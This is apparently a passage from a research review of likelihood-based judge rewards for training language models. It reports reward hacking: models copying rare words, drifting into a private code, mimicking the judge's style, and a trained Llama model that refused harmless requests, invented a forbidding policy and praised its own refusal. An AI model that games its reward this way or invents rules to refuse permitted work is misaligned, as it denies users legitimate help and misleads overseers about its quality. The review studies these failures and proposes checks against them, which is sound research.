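One message about an old man ended with "table" six times in a row and had no word for "man", but the second model still produced a German sentence about an older man. Another trained pair used "punk" to mean "child". "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 messages whose English reference contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

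The models could develop this private code because the second one was learning too. A frozen judge can't learn a new meaning for "punk", so the trained model can exploit only the associations the judge already has.

The messages also grew very long, because the first model wasn't rewarded for stopping. Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of the French sentence, which made the drift easier to measure but didn't prevent it.

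The language-model reward restored grammar more than meaning. In a separate test on translated talks, Lee and colleagues counted how often a word in the English reference also appeared in the model's translation. For determiners such as "the", the language-model reward raised this rate from 57% to 72%. For nouns it rose only from 38% to 39%, and for adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%. Adding a reward based on pictures raised the rate to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives. In one example, the model trained with only the language-model reward described an old man in a jacket, while the model trained with both rewards correctly described the jacket as black.

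Without the picture reward, the messages had a slightly lower loss under a language model but matched the English references less well. But the picture reward had little effect on its own, and it added only one or two points to the English score when combined with the language model. The standard deviation between runs was up to 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant, but their test compared sentences from one run of each method, so it doesn't account for differences between runs.

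### Imitating the judge's style

Rewarding a model for text that the judge scores as likely also favours patterns common in the judge's training data. In the translation experiment, the model trained with the language-model reward produced far too many quotation marks, which are common in the datasets used to train language models but rare in image captions. Its vocabulary on the development captions also shrank, from 2,867 different tokens before joint training to 2,438 after.

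The most direct remedy is to choose a judge trained on the kind of text the trained model should write. Replacing the WikiText judge with one trained on captions raised the English score from 21.63 to 25.05. A judge trained on both reached only 23.60, so more data did not make up for a poorer match in style. These models were small recurrent networks, and there is little direct evidence on how strongly a modern judge's style carries over to the model it trains. Subtracting the judge's loss on the answer without the question, as in the earlier loss differences, would cancel some preferences unrelated to the question.

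### Judges that write verdicts

Recent evidence on exploiting large language models mostly concerns judges that write verdicts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps to mathematical solutions, or wrote very few steps, to raise a reward model's score without getting more answers right.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their judges grade an answer from 0 to 9, and the reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. The reward therefore uses the probabilities of the grades, not of the answer's text. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the grades for training the judges and later graded the trained models as an independent standard.

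Most models trained against judges that gave a grade immediately eventually got the top grade from their own judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a list of criteria for each instruction didn't prevent it either.

Other judges reasoned before grading, and models trained against them kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b as well. Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The model refused harmless requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and added a note praising the refusal. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this pattern didn't solve the problem.

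The same Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The other two models Liu and colleagues trained scored lower than the Llama model, so the exploit's success also depended on the starting model.

This exploit wouldn't transfer directly to a judge that only measures loss, because such a judge produces no verdict that a false claim could influence. But standard refusals are common in chatbot text and probably have low loss, so a likelihood reward could still favour them.

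### KL penalties and multiple judges

The KL penalty is a weak defence against a profitable exploit. For a text t, it can be written as

β log π(t) + β × (loss on t under the reference model)

Once the trained model writes the exploit almost every time, the first term is close to zero. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the five copied words would then be 6.9 nats if the reference model gave them the same loss as the judge did, far less than the 59 nats they gain. The actual penalty would be even lower, because the reference model is given the story first, which makes words copied from it easier to predict. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with the judges that graded immediately, and the reward hacking still occurred.

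Using several judges helps if they have different weaknesses and the reward combines their scores carefully. Suppose an exploit gains 60 nats under one judge and loses 5 under another. Averaging the two changes would raise the reward by 27.5 nats, while using only the worse change would lower it by 5.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b gave the exploits low grades when the judges graded immediately, so including it in the reward could have discouraged the exploits. When the judges reasoned first, both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 gave the exploits high grades. Gpt-oss-120b's agreement with these judges is not very surprising, because they had learned from its reasoning. GPT-4.1's agreement is more worrying, because it is a separate model and used a different grading format.

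### The filtering conjecture

Hongler and colleagues recognise that players may exploit a judge's biases, but they point out that cognitive training selects games by how much they help with other games. If a game is too easy to hack, they conjecture that the model "will not learn new generalizable capabilities", so the selection process will filter the game out. They also note that a game can include an external reward for actually solving the problem.

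The selection formula shows when the reply would hold. Leaving aside code length and the outside benchmark, a new game's value is the product of its quality q and its novelty d:

q = A^(1−δ) and d = (B/C)^δ

A is the total improvement on earlier games after training on the new one, B is the improvement on the new game itself, and C is the improvement on the new game already gained from training on the earlier ones. δ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to novelty. If an exploit helps with no other game, A is zero, and the game's value is also zero as long as δ is below 1.

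If an exploit helps even slightly elsewhere, the formula can give its game a higher value than an honest one. With δ = 0.5, an honest game with A = 4, B = 10 and C = 10 has a value of 2, while a game with a new and very profitable exploit might have A = 1, B = 200 and C = 2, for a value of 10. An easy exploit produces a large improvement on its own game, and the novelty term rewards that.

When many games use the same judge, an exploit learned in one is likely to help in others. Copying rare words, for instance, would raise scores in every prompt game that doesn't effectively ban it. Hongler and colleagues consider only games that improve, and benefit from, every earlier game. This would exclude many narrow exploits, but not one that works throughout the collection. Once a game that teaches such an exploit enters the collection, later games that teach the same exploit get credit for improving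 the score on that earlier game.

The Llama model trained by Liu and colleagues is evidence against a strong version of the conjecture. Its exploit carried over to new instructions, a different judge and a different grading format, which would count as transfer under the formula. An outside benchmark would make the filter more reliable if a program checked the answers, but one graded by a language model could have the same weakness. Even a sound benchmark is only one of the terms added up to give a game's value, so the other terms can outweigh it if they are large enough.

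Hongler and colleagues' simulation can't test the conjecture because it calculates every score directly from the model's skills, so there is nothing to exploit. A direct test would include games with known exploits among the candidates and measure how often the formula selects those games.

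## Testing whether the score tracks correct answers

Gorbett and Shirazi base Cross-Model Entropy on the principle that answers unsurprising to a judge model "are likely correct or high quality", but they acknowledge in their limitations section that the reward measures lack of surprise rather than correctness. The exploits in the previous section all depend on this difference, which can also misdirect training when the model never finds an exploit.

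### How a familiar answer beats a true one

The probability a judge assigns to an answer depends partly on how well the judge's training text supports the claim, but also on how often people make that claim, how they usually word it and what style they write in. Reinforcement learning raises whatever the score measures, including parts unrelated to truth. Training can therefore favour a false answer when it is more familiar than the true one.

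This can happen even if the judge knows the truth. If the probability of a claim is the total probability of all the wordings that express it, then the loss on an answer splits into two parts:

loss(answer) = loss(claim) + loss(wording, given the claim)

A judge model can give the truth more total probability than a myth and still score each true answer lower, because that probability is split among many wordings. For example, a common false answer to which man-made structure is visible from the Moon is the Great Wall of China, while the correct answer is that none is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gives the truth 70% and the myth 30%. The myth has one standard wording, which gets the whole 30% and has a loss of 1.2 nats. The truth has 35 wordings, from "None" to "Nothing people have built can be seen from that far away", each with a probability of 2% and a loss of 3.9 nats.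 Every true answer therefore scores 2.7 nats below the myth.

Training makes this worse, as it did in the earlier example of a right answer split among six solutions. If the trained model starts with the judge's probabilities, the probability of the truth falls from 70% to 13% at the optimum with a KL penalty of β = 1, and to almost zero with β = 0.1.

If the judge had learned the myth as fact, the problem would be worse, and correcting for wording would not help. But under GRPO, familiarity does harm only when it differs between answers to the same prompt by enough to outweigh the effect of the judge's factual knowledge on the score. How often this happens has to be measured, so the objection doesn't prove that likelihood rewards must fail.

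### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied how the wording of an answer affects its score in multiple-choice tests. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower one. In another example, GPT-3 had to choose the reason a bar closed. It gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and an almost identical answer, with 3:30 as the time, about −20. "It was crowded" scored higher than either.

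Holtzman and colleagues' correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "because". This is the loss difference from an earlier section, with the phrase in place of an empty context. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. On ARC Easy, another set of science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the ARC Easy answers. The correction removes the effect of a phrase's familiarity, which can be good evidence for an answer.

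Holtzman and colleagues also reversed the questions in one dataset so that GPT-3 scored the same words for each answer. For example, "It was 3 AM so" and "It was crowded so" are both followed by "the bar closed", and only those last three words are scored. The two versions of the 3 AM answer then scored the same, about −12. They conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason plain likelihood does worse than their correction. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly than the example does. Reversing the questions raised plain likelihood's accuracy for four of the eight model sizes, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the largest, where it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%.

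Rewards based on a fixed target text resemble the reversed test, because the trained model's wording only changes the context. If the reward instead scores the trained model's own answer, the wording of that answer can affect the score directly.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from unlisted strings cannot change which option wins if their total probability is less than the gap between the top two options. If the top two options have 60% and 25% and everything else has 15%, the gap is 35 points, so the top option still wins. Answers of 200 tokens don't meet this condition, because nearly all the probability lies on texts outside any group of samples. The paper also shows that putting more probability on the answer choices does not always improve accuracy, so better wording won't correct every error.

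### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians call the log-likelihood of an outcome the log score. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% scores −0.61 on average, and one who says 90% scores −0.76.

This score encourages accuracy only in the judge, and only during the judge's own training, so using it as a reward does not necessarily make the trained model honest. The trained model chooses the answer that the judge scores. Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two possible answers. The trained model earns −0.36 if it always gives the first answer, but averages −0.61 if it gives the two answers in the proportions the judge predicts.

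The log-probability reward that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested encourages the trained model to report its real uncertainty, because the model has to predict a reference answer that the dataset fixes and it didn't choose. Their whole-answer probability reward isn't proper, meaning that a model can earn more by misstating its uncertainty. If the chance of rain is 70% and a forecaster's reward is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, forecasting rain with probability p earns 0.3 + 0.4p on average, which is highest when the forecaster claims to be certain of rain. This fits their finding that models trained on that reward were often confidently wrong.

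### Peer prediction

Some schemes use the log score to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. Miller and colleagues proposed the first of these, peer prediction, in 2005. It scores each report by how well it predicts another person's report on the same thing.

Suppose two people eat at the same restaurant. In this invented example, a diner who had a good meal should expect the other to report a good one with probability 80%, and a diner who had a bad meal should expect this with probability 30%. The scheme is given both probabilities and uses each diner's report to choose the forecast of the other's report. Lying after a good meal selects the wrong forecast without changing what the other diner reports, so a lie scores −1.03 on average, while an honest report scores −0.50.

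*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends this to written reviews. A reviewer's score is the log-probability that a language model, given their review, assigns to a second reviewer's text. Subtracting the log-probability the model assigns to that text without the first review would turn the score into a loss difference and leave the incentives unchanged.

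They prove that if the other reviewer is careful and honest, a reviewer can gain at most ε on average by lying. Here ε is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the true distribution of the other reviewer's text and the language model's prediction of it. Careful, honest reviewing also scores higher on average than making no effort, by at least the mutual information between the two reviews (how much one reveals about the other, in nats) minus ε. The proof relies on the log score being proper for whatever forecast a review produces, so a reviewer should gain no more than ε even by writing a bizarre review to exploit the language model.

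No comparable guarantee exists for rewarding a model's own likely text, which makes this the best argument that likelihood can encourage truthful answers. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The reviewers form their opinions independently once the item is given. A player who can see the target text, as in the reverse-prompt game, can simply copy from it.
- Different opinions lead to different expectations about the other review.
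- The other reviewer is honest and works hard.
- The language model predicts reviews accurately, and everyone knows this. Lu and colleagues themselves describe this assumption as strong.

The last assumption is especially hard to meet for long texts. If the language model's expected loss is 0.1 nats per token above the lowest possible, then ε is 20 nats for a 200-token review. That could be more than the information the two reviews share, and the guarantee would then be vacuous.

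Honest reports can also be wrong. Lu and colleagues mention the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?", which most people get wrong because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. Two language models with the same misconception could both report it honestly and score well. Lu and colleagues also cite 2016 work on peer grading that found an equilibrium in which everyone takes the same low-effort shortcut. Two models trained together might settle on such a shortcut, much as the translation models settled on "punk" for "child".

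Lu and colleagues add a second scheme that also gives the language model a summary of the item, such as a paper's abstract, so that a review that merely repeats the abstract earns nothing extra. They also have a language model rewrite the reviews in a standard style before scoring. On reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, average scores fell when they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, and fell further with GPT-3.5. The scheme with the summary penalised the machine-written reviews more heavily.

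*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) builds on this work to measure how informative different language models' reviews are. Both projects score finished reviews, so they can't show whether the scores would stay reliable if they were used to train a model.

### How well likelihood separates right from wrong

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, directly tested whether a judge's loss reveals errors. One model answered a question with greedy decoding, and another, the judge, processed the answer in a single forward pass. They used seven models with up to eight billion parameters, and the judge was always at least as accurate as the model it judged.

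The main measure is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the average AUROC over pairs of models whose accuracy differs by more than five points. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, with or without a passage to consult.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
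|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's perplexity on the answer | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Judge's entropy while reading the answer | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Judge's probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Whether the judge gives the same answer itself | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Spread of meaning in ten answers from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

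(Gorbett and Jana call the judge's entropy "Cross-Model Entropy", the name that Gorbett and Shirazi use for their likelihood reward. That reward corresponds to the perplexity row.)

The judge's perplexity predicts correctness far better than asking these judges for a verdict does. On mathematics, however, it ranks a right answer above a wrong one only 62% of the time. Having the judge solve the problem and comparing the two answers raises that figure to 89.8%. This takes much more computation, but a reward that is wrong in 38% of comparisons can be wasteful too.

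On some tasks, an independent judge's perplexity also tracks correct answers better than the first model's own entropy. On MMLU, the judge's perplexity averages 0.727 over all the pairs tested, compared with 0.595 for the first model's entropy. On TriviaQA without a passage, the first model's entropy does better, at 0.779 compared with 0.750.

The score works worst when the judge has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it judges. When Qwen2.5-7B judged Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, with accuracies only one point apart, the AUROC fell to 0.42, so wrong answers tended to look slightly more likely than right ones. Mistral's own entropy still reached an AUROC of 0.847. On MMLU, however, judges of similar ability from different families did as well as much stronger ones. Gorbett and Jana also note that perplexity can penalise an answer the judge knows if the wording is unfamiliar.

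These figures are also limited as a guide to training because they compare answers to different questions, while GRPO compares answers to the same question. In an invented example, a model answers an easy question and a hard question eight times each. On the easy question, seven right answers score −5 each and one wrong answer scores −3. On the hard question, one right answer scores −20 and seven wrong answers score −17 each. Pooling all 16 answers gives an AUROC of 0.77, higher than the MMLU average, because the easy question has higher scores and more right answers. Yet within each question, every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, so training would reinforce the errors.

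Yu and colleagues, whose reward is the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens, made the more relevant comparison by ranking answers to the same question. They sampled eight answers per question, had people mark each one, and kept 50 mathematical and 50 general questions that had both right and wrong answers. A rule-based checker had an AUC of 0.95 on mathematics and 0.61 on general questions, and a trained checking model had 0.92 and 0.69. The probability reward beat the trained checker by at least 2% on mathematics and 20% on general questions, even when the model computing it had only 0.5 billion parameters. Its average correlation with answer length was only −0.06.

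This is good evidence for rewards that use a reference answer, but it provides little evidence about a judge that doesn't have one. The answers also came from a model that hadn't trained on this reward, and a ranking that works on ordinary answers may fail on answers selected for their scores.

### A test before training

The same design can test any judge before training:

1. Choose several hundred checkable questions that resemble the intended training prompts. Sample at least eight answers to each from the untrained model, with the same settings as in training.
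2. Mark the answers, and keep the questions with both right and wrong ones. If no program can check the task, people can mark the answers to about 50 questions, as in the work by Yu and colleagues.
3. For each question, calculate the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Average these shares over the questions.
4. Do the same with the answer's length, the trained model's own loss and a judge with random weights. A judge that can't beat these adds nothing.
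5. Compare the average GRPO advantage of the right answers with that of the wrong ones, after any clipping or squashing.
6. Add some written test pairs, such as a common misconception against a correct answer in unusual words, and a direct answer against a padded one.

Adding questions improves the estimate more than adding answers per question. If the share in step 3 has a standard deviation of 0.25 between questions, the standard error of the average is 0.035 with 50 questions and 0.011 with 500.

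Step 5 is necessary because rankings ignore how far apart the scores are. Suppose four right answers score −10, −10, −10 and −40, and four wrong ones all score −12. The right answer scores higher in 75% of the right-wrong pairs, but the average score for right answers is only −17.5. Their advantages therefore add up to a negative number, and the update discourages them on balance. Clipping the scores at −15 raises their average to −11.25, which is above −12, so the update encourages them on balance.

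A high result in step 3 makes training worth trying but doesn't show how long it is safe to train. If answers to the real task can't be checked, the judge may also do worse on that task than on the checkable questions.

### A test during training

Once training starts, the graph of the reward should also show accuracy on held-out checkable questions, the score from a judge not used in training (preferably from a different model family), and the share of right–wrong pairs that the reward ranks correctly, measured again on fresh answers. All the numbers in this example are invented, and both judges' scores are mean log-likelihoods per token.

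| Updates | Reward from training judge | Score from unused judge | Accuracy | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.20 | −1.25 | 40% | 68% |
| 100 | −1.05 | −1.12 | 44% | 66% |
| 200 | −0.93 | −1.03 | 47% | 61% |
| 300 | −0.81 | −1.04 | 45% | 52% |
| 400 | −0.70 | −1.11 | 38% | 44% |

If we looked only at the reward, we would continue training. The fall in accuracy from 47% to 45% could easily be chance, because with 500 test questions the standard error of each accuracy is about 2.2 points. But by update 300 the score from the unused judge has stopped improving, and the reward ranks pairs little better than a coin flip. By update 400 the reward tends to be higher for wrong answers. We should therefore stop training at update 300 and go back to the version saved at update 200.

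The share of correctly ranked pairs can fall without exploitation, because training may have removed the obviously bad answers and left ones that are harder to rank. The fall is more worrying if accuracy or the unused judge's score stalls at the same time.

A judge that wasn't used in training but also measures likelihood will probably give familiar text higher scores, as the training judge does. For short answers, a model that solves each problem itself and compares results is a better check, given the 0.898 on GSM8K. Another option is a judge that writes verdicts, but the Llama model that Liu and colleagues trained also fooled GPT-4.1, so someone still needs to read samples. If the accuracy figures are used to decide when to stop, the final result should come from a separate set of questions.

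### Comparison with outcome rewards

An outcome reward with a sound checker avoids the central objection to a likelihood reward, because a familiar wrong answer gets no reward. But it often can't distinguish between the answers in a group. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers include a right one, and the model learns nothing about correctness from the rest. A likelihood reward ranks the answers in nearly every group, but it may rank them wrongly.

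Outcome rewards also have flaws. A program can pass weak tests without solving the problem, and a rule-based checker can reject a good answer, as the 0.61 on general questions shows. Rewarding only the result can also make a model overconfident. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the outcome reward raised the perplexity on reference answers from 13.1 to 34.9, a larger rise than under the probability reward.

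In *Agon*, Beliaev (2026) objects that outcome rewards ignore the reasoning and encourage a model to write more. In his experiments, ordinary GRPO lengthened the average solution from 6,100 to 8,100 tokens while raising accuracy by seven points. Agon trains two models against each other. One drafts a solution, and the other reads a summary of it before solving the same problem.

The rewards come from a checker and don't use likelihoods, although Beliaev describes the models as grading each other. The model that reads the draft earns 2 points for a correct answer, 1 more if the draft was wrong, and up to 0.5 for the right format. On 300 hard mathematics problems, a pair based on Qwen3-0.6B reached 61%, compared with 35% for a GRPO model that got a second pass to refine its own answer. Beliaev ran each method once and used the test problems to choose the better order of the two models. The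 gain, if it holds up, supports using a second model to provide drafts, but it isn't evidence that a second model's loss can identify correct answers.

Yu and colleagues also added their probability reward to a rule-based reward for mathematics. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva. They argue that if the correct answer is 200, 199 deserves more credit than 1. That is reasonable if 199 came from a small mistake in good reasoning, but a wrong method can also produce a number close to the right one.
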